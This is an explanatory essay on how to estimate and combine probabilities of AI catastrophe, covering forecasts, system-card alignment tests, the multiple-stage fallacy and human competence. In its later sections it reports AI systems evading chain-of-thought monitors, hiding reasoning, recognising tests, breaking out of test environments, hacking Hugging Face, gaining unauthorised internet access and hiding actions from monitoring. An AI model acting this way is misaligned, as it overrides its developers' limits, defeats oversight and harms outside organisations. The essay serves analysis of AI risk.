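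Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gave more recent estimates in a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his colleagues propose Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China would ban runaway AI progress and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence would arrive in about 2040 under the deal, rather than within a few years. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. His team gives a 5–20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, happens.

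Much of the difference comes from how much time developers would have. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment because a clever misaligned system could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. He also expects that developers would need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps repeat some of their training. A race leaves no room for such delays, whereas under Plan A the pause could continue until alignment was solved.

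He considers loss of control more likely than not but doesn't give a number. If we assume he means 60%, and treat loss of control and total catastrophe as the same outcome, the risk is near 15% if governments make the deal and near 60% if they don't. The overall risk is then about 58% if the deal has a 5% chance and 51% if it has a 20% chance. Each overall figure averages the risks with and without a deal, so it doesn't describe either situation. A single probability for "alignment is solved in time" also includes a guess about politics, usually an unstated one. Anyone who then lists adequate governance as a separate condition with its own probability counts that guess twice.

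Past treaties offer some evidence about the odds of such a deal, but Kokotajlo points to two differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A country's own missiles are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. He thinks AI could pose both dangers, which gives governments more reason to restrain it than they had with nuclear weapons. His argument is sensible, but it also makes the history of arms control only a rough guide, so the range of 5–20% remains a judgement.

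### Tests of current systems: alignment

Developers now test their models for signs of misalignment before release and publish the results, so this condition has more data behind it than most. Anthropic sums up its findings in words rather than numbers. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model and its test results, again rated the alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new worrying alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had also rated very low.

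These ratings are hard to turn into probabilities. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic, which sells the model, as judging its risk to be very low but higher than for models it released before Mythos Preview. So the risk can rise from one generation to the next while the main label stays the same, and nobody outside the company can tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

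*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, gives more specific reasons for caution. It argues that Anthropic's reassurance in some places goes further than its evidence, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Some tests may not measure what they are supposed to. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. The judges that grade its behaviour are very similar AI models and may share the same blind spots. The critique also notes that Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, reasoning that the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. The low rating therefore depends partly on earlier work on a different model.

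A clean result is more reassuring when the tests are more likely to catch a misaligned model. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If they catch only half, a pass lowers it to about 11%. So if tests become worse at catching misaligned models, a developer can report better behaviour even though there is less reason to trust the model.

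Something like this may have happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. One of the main ways to check a model is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found this text substantially less useful for monitoring Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though OpenAI based that finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and found that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

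These good results may mean that Astra is better behaved, which would slightly improve the odds for alignment. But OpenAI is now less able to notice if it isn't, so the results are weaker evidence than the same results would have been for Sol.

The evidence could become even thinner. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same parts of the network several times so that more of the reasoning can happen without appearing as text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard to prevent this. If the experts are right, forecasters may know less about the alignment of the models of 2028 than about those of 2026, even though more people are testing them.

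The condition is also about systems able to overpower humanity, while all the data come from systems that can't, and better testing wouldn't close that gap. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about how much a good record on today's models shows. Those who expect misalignment to appear gradually can treat it as real evidence, but those who share Yudkowsky's view that the worst problems appear only in very capable systems will learn almost nothing from it.

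### Tests of current systems: misuse

For misuse, developers mostly measure what a model can do. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds, and Astra is the first model to reach Critical, the highest threshold for cybersecurity. According to Forkast, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance.

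This is strong evidence that one obstacle to a serious cyberattack has weakened. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of catastrophe, because someone must also want to cause one, get access to the model's full abilities, and defeat defenders who may have the same tools. These conditions are each uncertain, and a capability test measures none of them. An alignment rating doesn't measure them either, because Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 explicitly excludes harm in which people's deliberate actions play a central part.

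How much AI helps people make biological weapons is harder to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, but a model can provide a lot of information without enabling a beginner to do delicate work by hand. The studies of attack plans that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite did not test such work.

A more direct experiment would give beginners real laboratory tasks, let a random half of them use AI, and compare how many in each group succeed. But for safety, the tasks would have to involve harmless organisms. The result would apply only to the models in the trial, which newer ones might surpass before publication. And a trial with a few hundred ordinary volunteers could easily miss the effect that matters most, which is any help AI gives to a rare person who is determined, patient and already half-trained.

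Kokotajlo thinks people can mostly manage misuse by terrorists and other weak actors, except with biological weapons, where he shares Barnett and Scher's doubts about defence. If they are right, cybersecurity, the part of misuse with the best test results, may not determine whether the condition holds.

### Conditions with almost no data

Governance and restraint by developers lie somewhere in the middle. Nobody can test them, but people can watch how companies and governments behave as AI improves, including how they respond to incidents. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. However, past behaviour may not predict what the same people would do with far more at stake.

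A stable aftermath has no comparable record, because it concerns a world that does not exist yet. Even a long peaceful period in that world could be misleading. A civilisation with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year would have a 37% chance of getting through its first century unharmed, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. A hundred peaceful years would therefore be poor evidence of safety, and forecasters have to estimate the odds before any of those years have passed.

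The estimates also depend on which futures count as stable failures. A reader of *Graphical representations* complained that Christiano's figures count every future as either good or irreversibly ruined, leaving out terrible regimes that eventually end. The reader imagined AI keeping a single immortal dictator in power and asked whether the dictator might mellow. The reader cited evidence that people seem to become slightly more agreeable with age, and wondered whether this trend would continue for thousands of years.

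## How should the separate probabilities be combined?

Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. Suppose someone picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, then tosses it five times. Each toss has a 50% chance of heads, so multiplying gives about a 3% chance of five heads. The true chance is 50%, because the choice of coin determines all five tosses.

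### The chain rule

The correct method, which mathematicians call the chain rule, allows for links of this kind. For three conditions it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here P(A) is the chance that A holds, and P(B given A) is the chance that B holds if A does. For three tosses of the trick coin, the rule gives 50% × 100% × 100%, or 50%.

The rule holds whether or not the conditions are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes this and uses the rule to work out the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in permanent ruin. If the conditions are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), so P(A) and P(B) can simply be multiplied.

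Applying the rule to the conditions for a good outcome from AI requires supposing that the earlier conditions have been met and asking what else would then probably be true. For instance, if developers have solved alignment in time, they probably had a long time to work on it or took safety seriously, and in either case reckless competitors are less likely to be a problem. Most evidence about a single condition comes from the world today, so it is of little help in estimating how likely that condition would be once the others had been met.

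Carlsmith's report shows, on a small scale, how a premise's probability depends on what is assumed. He gives a 40% chance that alignment is much harder than misalignment, assuming strong incentives to build APS systems. The shorter version of his argument leaves out that assumption and lowers the figure to 35%, because without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. Since he gives strong incentives an 80% chance, these figures imply a chance of about 15% if incentives are weak. Of the three figures, only the 40% belongs in his six-premise calculation.

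### The multiple-stage fallacy

People often use the chain rule badly, and the best-known example comes from American politics. Early in the 2016 presidential campaign, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate, which Trump later became. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) explains that Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump an even chance of surviving each, which made his chance of surviving all six 1 in 64.

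Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam point out that Trump's rivals faced similar hurdles, such as keeping public attention, withstanding scrutiny and winning early states. If each of the 17 candidates had a 1 in 64 chance, their chances would add up to only about 27%, even though somebody had to win. They think Silver's main mistake was ignoring the links between stages. Whatever helps a candidate through one stage tends to help with the next, and winning creates momentum.

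One surprising result can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong, since events given a 2% chance should happen about one time in fifty. Silver noted that a forecast is hard to judge from a single event, but he concluded that his early forecasts had been overconfident. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he thought most of the problem may have been that he had made educated guesses without a statistical model. He also warned against overcorrecting. The episode illustrates the mistake well but doesn't show how common it is.

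Yudkowsky named it the multiple-stage fallacy about ten years ago. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes his description in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Yudkowsky breaks the fallacy into three errors:

- People don't change their minds enough after each stage. They say they are assuming the earlier stages have happened, but don't think through what that would mean.
- They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome, so that some of the listed stages are unnecessary.
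- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

The way to deal with other routes is to multiply along each route and then add up the results, making sure that no case counts twice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this with the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The other two terms are chances that the takeover ends in doom, because the AI is not both well aligned and willing to accept correction. If all four are 50%, the first route alone gives 12.5%, and the two routes together give almost 19%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise adds a term for permanent ruin without an earlier catastrophe, for instance through a gradual loss of human influence.

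Harms was replying to a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone or permanently takes control. The blogger described five ways humanity could avoid this.

| Way to escape | Chance, if the earlier ones fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% |
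| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had assumed at each step that the earlier ones had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument depends on. Harms answered that someone can say they are assuming the earlier failures and still not take them seriously enough. Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five steps leave out, including misuse, which the blogger had separately put at 8%.

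Harms has a good case on the middle steps. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than people hoped, so the more sophisticated methods are also less likely to work. If those fail too, the people in charge may be the sort who ignore near misses. Lowering the second 70% to 40%, and the 60% to 40%, would triple the risk to about 8%. That is still far below the figures of over 90% that MIRI's leaders give, so most of the disagreement must be about how hard alignment is, not how to combine probabilities.

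*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, makes the broader claim that estimating a probability by multiplying through stages gives answers that are systematically too low. Its author is 75% confident in the post's claims. If the post is right, the error must come from the numbers people put into the chain rule or from routes to the outcome that they leave out, because the rule itself is always true. A low answer doesn't prove that someone made a mistake, since some outcomes really are unlikely.

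### Why long lists of successes give low odds

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares observes that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step of an argument a probability of about 50%. The final probability for an argument with n steps is then around 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, which is one reason Soares distrusted it.

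This applies equally to a list of successes. Someone who gives each of five conditions a 50% chance will conclude that humanity has a 3% chance of meeting them all. With fifteen conditions, about as many as Soares lists, the chance is about 1 in 33,000. Soares doesn't multiply his conditions this way, but readers who do should be as suspicious of the result as he is of Carlsmith's 5%.

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) models a civilisation facing N independent threats. To represent complete ignorance about each threat, it treats every survival rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Before any evidence comes in, the average survival rate for each threat is therefore 50%, and the civilisation's chance of surviving them all is 1 in 2ᴺ. With ten threats, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Counting one of the threats as two would halve the calculated chance without putting the civilisation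 in any more danger.

Harms makes a similar point with an example about time. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and someone gives each year a 99% chance of survival because that seems reasonable for a year they know nothing about. Multiplying these gives a 63% chance of disaster within the century. But if people have lived alongside superintelligence until 2092, they have very probably found some stable arrangement, so the chance of surviving 2093 should be well above 99%. Harms meant this as a criticism of an optimist, but it also applies to pessimists who multiply the probabilities of a long series of successes.

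The same warning applies to some arguments about alignment. Yudkowsky says that a system's good behaviour in training has to carry over to dangerous situations. Suppose two dozen things change between training and those situations, and each has a 95% chance of doing no harm. If the changes are independent, the chance that none of them does harm is only 29%. To get 90%, one would need to be about 99.6% sure that each change does no harm, and few people would claim to be that sure.

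However, the two dozen changes may not be independent problems. Image generators had to get hands, birds, shadows and pleasing colour combinations right, and a sceptic could once have listed each as a separate reason to expect failure. In practice, the same training process dealt with nearly all of them. One training process might likewise produce the many parts of good behaviour, in which case we could infer little about the odds from the number of changes. The comparison is imperfect because developers could keep correcting image generators that drew six-fingered hands, whereas Yudkowsky expects only one critical try at alignment.

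Listing ways to fail can exaggerate the danger too. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a true probability of 1%, the total risk is just under 10%. Someone who guesses 5% for each will put the total at about 40%. This error is harder to catch when people give no figures and say only that the case for disaster is disjunctive, because nobody can check whether they have overestimated each route.

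### Arguments that really do have many steps

Carlsmith takes the multiple-stage fallacy seriously, but he doesn't think people should avoid long arguments because of it. He notes that some conclusions require many things to be true, and that putting an argument into very few premises can hide this. Someone who asks only "Will AI go well?" and answers 80% may never notice how many assumptions that answer depends on. Carlsmith suggests that expanding his own argument into many more premises could be useful, although he doesn't attempt it.

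In his replies to Soares, he says that every argument has some amount of "true conjunctiveness", and that a good breakdown shows that amount and no more. Even the steps in the prediction about the lottery, the lightning and the shark can be linked. If you won the lottery just before the date in the prediction, he says, you should start to suspect that whoever made it had some strange power of foresight. The lightning and the shark would then be much more likely than they had seemed.

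He gives a more ordinary example of a chief executive who announces a very detailed plan for a company. Taken as a forecast by an outsider, the plan would probably fail somewhere. But the executive can push each part through, and may have chosen the plan because its parts fit together, so success with one part is evidence that the others will succeed. For AI, this suggests that a list of conditions is more likely to be met in full if a capable group is working on all of them than if each depends on chance.

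Carlsmith advises turning any underlying cause into a separate premise. If the 2016 election depended on whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely that was, then estimate his chances if he was and if he wasn't. This is better than guessing at six stages separately, because it makes the forecaster state how the stages are linked. Carlsmith admits that finding the right breakdown takes a kind of taste, which leaves room for disputes like his with Soares over the case for survival.

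### An example with a common factor

Suppose a good outcome requires five conditions, each with a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Now suppose instead that there is a common factor, meaning an underlying variable that makes several conditions succeed or fail together. The one writers on AI mention most is how competent humanity is. Say there is a 50% chance that the world is competent, in which case each condition has a 95% chance of holding, and a 50% chance that it isn't, in which case each has only a 25% chance. Within each kind of world, the conditions are independent. Each condition still has a 60% chance overall, because 60% is halfway between 95% and 25%. The chance that all five hold, however, is

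0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ = 39%

or nearly five times as high. Almost all of this comes from the competent world, since the other world has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting all five.

Working through the same case with the chain rule gives the same answer and shows how far each estimate has to rise.

| Condition | Chance if independent | Chance given the earlier successes, with the common factor |
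|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 94% |
| 5 | 60% | 95% |
| All five | 8% | 39% |

One success raises the chance that the world is competent from 50% to 79%, and three raise it to 98%. Soares thinks people fail to adjust their probabilities this way. He argues that when the future has already passed through one or two surprising stages, some force is probably linking all the stages, and later probabilities should become so extreme that adding more stages hardly matters.

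Extending the list to ten conditions lowers the chance of meeting them all from 8% to 0.6% if the conditions are independent, but only from 39% to 30% with the common factor. Adding more conditions that depend on the same factor therefore strengthens a pessimist's case much less than simple multiplication suggests.

But suppose the chance of a competent world is 10% instead of 50%. The chance of meeting all five conditions then falls back to 8%. Each condition now has a 32% chance of being met, so if they were independent, the chance of meeting all five would be about 0.3%. The common factor makes success more than twenty times as likely, but humanity will still probably fail. Correlation limits what a longer list of conditions can prove, but it does not by itself make success likely. Someone who accepts that the conditions are correlated still has to estimate the chance that all of them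 will be met.

The example also assumes an unusually strong common factor. If each condition had an 80% chance in the competent world and a 40% chance in the other, its overall chance would still be 60%, but the chance of meeting all five would be 17% rather than 39%. That is about double the figure for independent conditions, so even a moderate link matters, but a good outcome would still be unlikely.

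Carlsmith doubts that some of the conditions are closely related in reality. The difficulty of alignment, for example, seems unrelated to how soon AGI arrives or how well civilisation responds. He thinks the stronger links may be in our evidence. If several of Yudkowsky's unusual claims are true, people have more reason to believe the others, even if none causes another. Carlsmith therefore suggests a much shorter argument, in which we estimate how likely AGI is by 2070 and then how likely Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI are to be right about what follows.

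The reviews of Carlsmith's report fit this idea. Soares was more pessimistic than Lifland, and Lifland more pessimistic than Carlsmith, about alignment, damage and disempowerment, so each man seems to have a general outlook that affects all his answers. The superforecaster panel did not follow this pattern, since it was more pessimistic than Carlsmith only about alignment. Three people and one panel are too few to settle how strong the link is.

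Conditions can be linked because they share a cause, such as institutional competence, or only because the same theory predicts how each will turn out. The calculation should include both kinds of link, because these probabilities express how confident someone should be. If competence does drive several conditions, making institutions more competent improves the odds of all of them at once, but if the conditions are linked only through a theory, there may be nothing people could change to improve them all together.

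Correlation has the opposite effect when humanity needs only one success out of several. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes this point about layers of protection against AI. If one layer disappears whenever another does, a model that counts four layers may in effect have only two. Suppose in the original example, with its 50% chance of a competent world, any one of the five successes would be enough. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 99%. The common factor lowers it to 88%, because in the incompetent world all five may fail together. Someone who argues that correlation makes a long list of requirements easier to meet should also accept that it makes backup plans less reliable.

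### The highest and lowest possible odds

Even without knowing how the conditions are linked, one can calculate limits on the chance that they all hold. The upper limit is the chance of the least likely condition. The lower limit is the sum of the separate chances minus (n − 1), where n is the number of conditions, or zero if the result is negative. This is the worst case, in which conditions fail together as rarely as possible, so at least one fails in as many possible futures as it can.

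| Chance of each of five conditions | Lowest possible chance of all five | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 8% | 60% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |

When each condition is in serious doubt, the separate probabilities allow a wide range of combined answers. Two people could agree on 60% for every condition and still disagree about whether a good outcome is impossible or more likely than not. When each condition is very likely, simple multiplication, which assumes the conditions are independent, is a cautious method. It gives nearly the lowest answer possible, so links between the conditions could raise the probability of a good outcome a great deal but lower it only slightly.

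When success on one condition makes another less likely, the chance of meeting both is lower than the product of their separate probabilities. Alignment and the prevention of misuse may conflict in this way, because some alignment methods also make AI more useful to a would-be dictator. Suppose each has a 60% chance on its own. If they were independent, the chance of achieving both would be 36%. If solving alignment lowers the chance of preventing misuse to 40%, the chance of both is only 24%. Adding three more conditions at 60%, all independent of the others, the chance of meeting all five drops from about 8% to about 5% because of this conflict.

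If every available policy met some of the conditions by giving up another, the chance of meeting all five could be zero even though each had a 60% chance of being met. Barnett and Scher's comparison of four policies is a mild case of this, because none of the four keeps the risks of misuse, war and lock-in all low. A better policy might avoid the conflict. If it raised the chance of each condition to 95%, the chance of meeting all five would be at least 75%, however the conditions were linked.

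## Does every condition depend on how competent humanity is?

Soares expected readers to object that his conditions are correlated. He had often warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he imagined them accusing him of committing it in reverse with his list of required successes. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, because he thinks they all depend on how competent humanity is. So however many problems he adds to the list, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

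The minimum chance of survival is a little lower than the chance that Soares is wrong about competence, because a competent civilisation could still fail. If there is a 10% chance that he is wrong, and a competent humanity would survive 80% of the time, the chance of survival is at least 8%. Adding problems to the list doesn't change this as long as a competent humanity could handle them too.

Soares's estimate of over 90% for ruin therefore depends less on the fifteen or so conditions than on one belief, that humanity's competence is low and will stay low. He more or less accepts this. He says his argument would fail if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He suspects that many people expect this to happen, but only in fields they don't know well. Engineers can see that the technical work is going badly but assume that policymakers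 are doing their part well, and policymakers assume the same about engineers.

### Why known problems go unsolved

Writers on AI risk call this kind of competence civilizational adequacy, meaning how well humanity's institutions recognise and solve important problems. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, explains how it can be low even when most people are clever and mean well. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, extends an idea from financial economics to the rest of society. An ordinary investor can't expect to find an obviously underpriced share, because professionals would already have bought it. Yudkowsky asks where else we can rely on others to have already taken the good opportunities. An adequate medical system, for example, would already be using any well-known way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each.

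One of his examples of inadequacy concerns babies whose intestines can't absorb food. American hospitals fed many of them through a vein with a formula based on soybean oil, which could fatally damage the liver. The hospitals kept using it long after doctors had evidence that a fish-oil formula, already in use in Europe, was safer. Although nobody wanted the babies to die, the people who could have changed the system didn't have enough reason to do it.

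Yudkowsky traces such failures to three causes. Decision-makers may gain little from deciding well, or may even lose by it. They may be unable to get the information they need, often because the people who have it can't prove they are telling the truth. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, an arrangement that nobody can improve by changing only their own behaviour. For example, researchers may all resent a prestigious journal's fees, but each still has to publish there as long as employers judge them by it.

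All of this applies to AI. A chief executive who delays a release loses customers at once, while the whole world shares the gain in safety. A regulator may be unable to tell a real solution to alignment from a fake one. Developers might each want everyone to slow down, yet keep going because a company that slowed down alone would only give up its lead. Soares has a plausible reason to expect his conditions to fail together, because the same few causes could defeat governance, restraint and technical alignment.

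But *Inadequate Equilibria* also gives us a reason not to treat competence as a single quantity. Its stated purpose is to help readers guess where society will be effective and where it won't, so Yudkowsky expects competence to vary. The same civilisation can price shares very well and still feed sick babies badly. Competence also depends on incentives, which can change much faster than people's intelligence. For example, if all the leading developers had to slow down at once, none would fall behind the others.

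### The evidence from COVID

Soares's main evidence for low competence is the response to COVID-19. He says the American federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use any. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the pandemic a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risks and predicted that humanity would waste it. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more dangerous to study them. He thought this research had very doubtful benefits, huge risks, and only a handful of academics defending it. If governments couldn't stop that, he argued, they would hardly restrain an industry that makes enormous amounts of money and visibly improves people's lives.

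Soares (2022) wrote in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that in early 2021 he had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most efficient ways to do good, to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as a practice run for AI. By late 2022, he said, they had achieved approximately nothing. The government was still funding research that he thought made pandemics more likely, and was putting no serious money into work that might help. A commenter said that a proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill, and blamed a lack of grassroots support.

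Other readers thought he was generalising from one bad case. One, who had been in Britain during the pandemic, came away believing that policy was easy to influence. Another listed threats that governments had dealt with energetically, such as the Y2K computer bug and the Soviet nuclear weapons that the United States helped to secure and dismantle through the Nunn–Lugar programme. This reader thought a government's response depends on things like whether a threat affects decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrives and whether anyone has a response ready. Kokotajlo thought the best counterargument was that a government can be good at one task and bad at another that is objectively easier. He suggested that this might leave a 10% chance of sane government behaviour on AGI.

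A defender of Soares answered that AGI is a much harder problem than Y2K or anything else governments have managed, so their past successes don't show that they can handle AGI. On this view, COVID was a rare test of whether outside advisers could make a government perform far better than usual, and the advisers could not even get it to perform normally.

That is a fair argument against relying on advisers. COVID is weaker evidence that governments are incompetent in general, because the same American government that bungled testing also helped companies produce effective vaccines within a year. There has also been a little progress on Soares's test case. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This falls far short of the worldwide ban Soares had asked about.

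### Nuclear accidents and helpful over-caution

Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the reaction to much smaller nuclear disasters. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no proven deaths, and the 1986 accident at Chernobyl killed far fewer people than COVID. Yet both helped turn much of the public in rich countries against nuclear power for decades. Italy closed all its reactors after Chernobyl. So people can react strongly to a limited disaster if they already fear the technology.

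Their reaction may have been unwise, since countries with less nuclear power have often burned more coal, which kills many people through air pollution. Carlsmith argues that this sort of incompetence may help with AI. He mentions people's natural suspicion of new and ethically strange technologies such as cloning, the backlash against small accidents with self-driving cars, and intense regulation. He also expects long delays between building an AI system and using it widely, which he attributes mainly to bureaucracy and fear of anything new, and much less to developers taking special care about extinction.

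If he is right, greater competence makes some conditions easier to meet and others harder. A timid, overregulated world might restrain reckless developers more easily than an efficient one would, even if it were worse at nearly everything else. However, fear doesn't solve the technical problem, and frightened people don't necessarily restrain the most dangerous projects. They may block a data centre near their homes and never hear about a secret military programme. In the scenario from Windows on Theory, a public backlash against AI is one of the first steps towards a war.

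Yudkowsky thinks nuclear technology was easier to control than AI will be. In a passage quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he notes that not every country can mine uranium, that centrifuges were hard to build, and that bombs made no money for their owners. He compares AGI to a bomb that produces gold but ignites the atmosphere if its owner increases the output past some unpredictable point. Nuclear power had defenders too, but never an industry with as much to gain from continuing as the AI industry has.

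### The difficulty of alignment is a separate matter

Competence alone doesn't determine the outcome. Carlsmith, who doubts that all the conditions are linked, noted that a badly run government doesn't make alignment any harder. He gives some probability to AI systems simply doing what developers train them to do, in which case even a careless world might reach a good outcome. Competence makes the most difference when alignment is harder than that, but not so hard that even a very careful world might fail.

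Soares has a partial answer, because he cares about whether developers solve alignment in time, and the time available depends on competence. He expects solving alignment to take longer than the period between the first team getting a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying a dangerous one, though he doesn't expect it to be the hardest technical problem humanity has faced. He thinks that only a huge coordination effort could make that period much longer, and that our civilisation seems incapable of organising one. Carlsmith is less worried about this period, because he expects researchers to spend years beforehand working with weaker systems that already show the real problem, with increasing help from AI tools.

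How competent humanity needs to be depends on how difficult the problem turns out to be. Two people could agree about how badly governments work and still disagree about humanity's chances of survival, because one thinks alignment needs two years of serious work and the other thinks it needs thirty.

### Predictions about warning shots

Because they disagreed about competence, Soares and Carlsmith made different predictions about warning shots. Soares expected civilisation to fail to learn from any AI failure it survived. He thought such a failure probably wouldn't even slow research, because business interests would be too strong and researchers would tell themselves that the system had gone wrong only because it was too stupid. He also predicted that companies would respond badly to clear signs of danger in their own systems. If an AI system drew up plans to kill everyone, he said, its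 developers would retrain it until the plans no longer appeared, and then carry on.

Carlsmith thought that the head of an AI company who saw such plans would be much more alarmed than that. He also described a disaster that he thought would change everything. In it, a rogue AI system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before governments stop it by shutting down the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could easily imagine research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb anyone who assembled too many chips. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but doubted that an AI system able to do so much harm would stop short of killing everyone.

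One reader of Soares's 2022 post suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down or focus on safety even if governments changed nothing, which might give researchers a couple of extra years. Another reader had set up a prediction market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The market stood at 7%.

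### The incidents of 2026 and how companies responded

Events in 2026 tested some of these predictions. In July, a large number of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a broad review of what its agents had been doing. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also had incidents, including one in which its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

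These incidents were small by the standards of the earlier debate. None of those that leading developers had disclosed by November caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Carlsmith's fourth premise requires $1 trillion of damage.

The companies nevertheless stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI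 also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Employees circulated a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised to match that commitment.

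Matching promises are one way out of the trap Yudkowsky describes, because neither company falls behind the other by keeping its word. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than slowing down, and Anthropic, a company known for caution, had recently shown how hard it is to commit to that. In February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, it dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

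Outside evaluators can find weaknesses that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and reported in October. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

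### How governments responded

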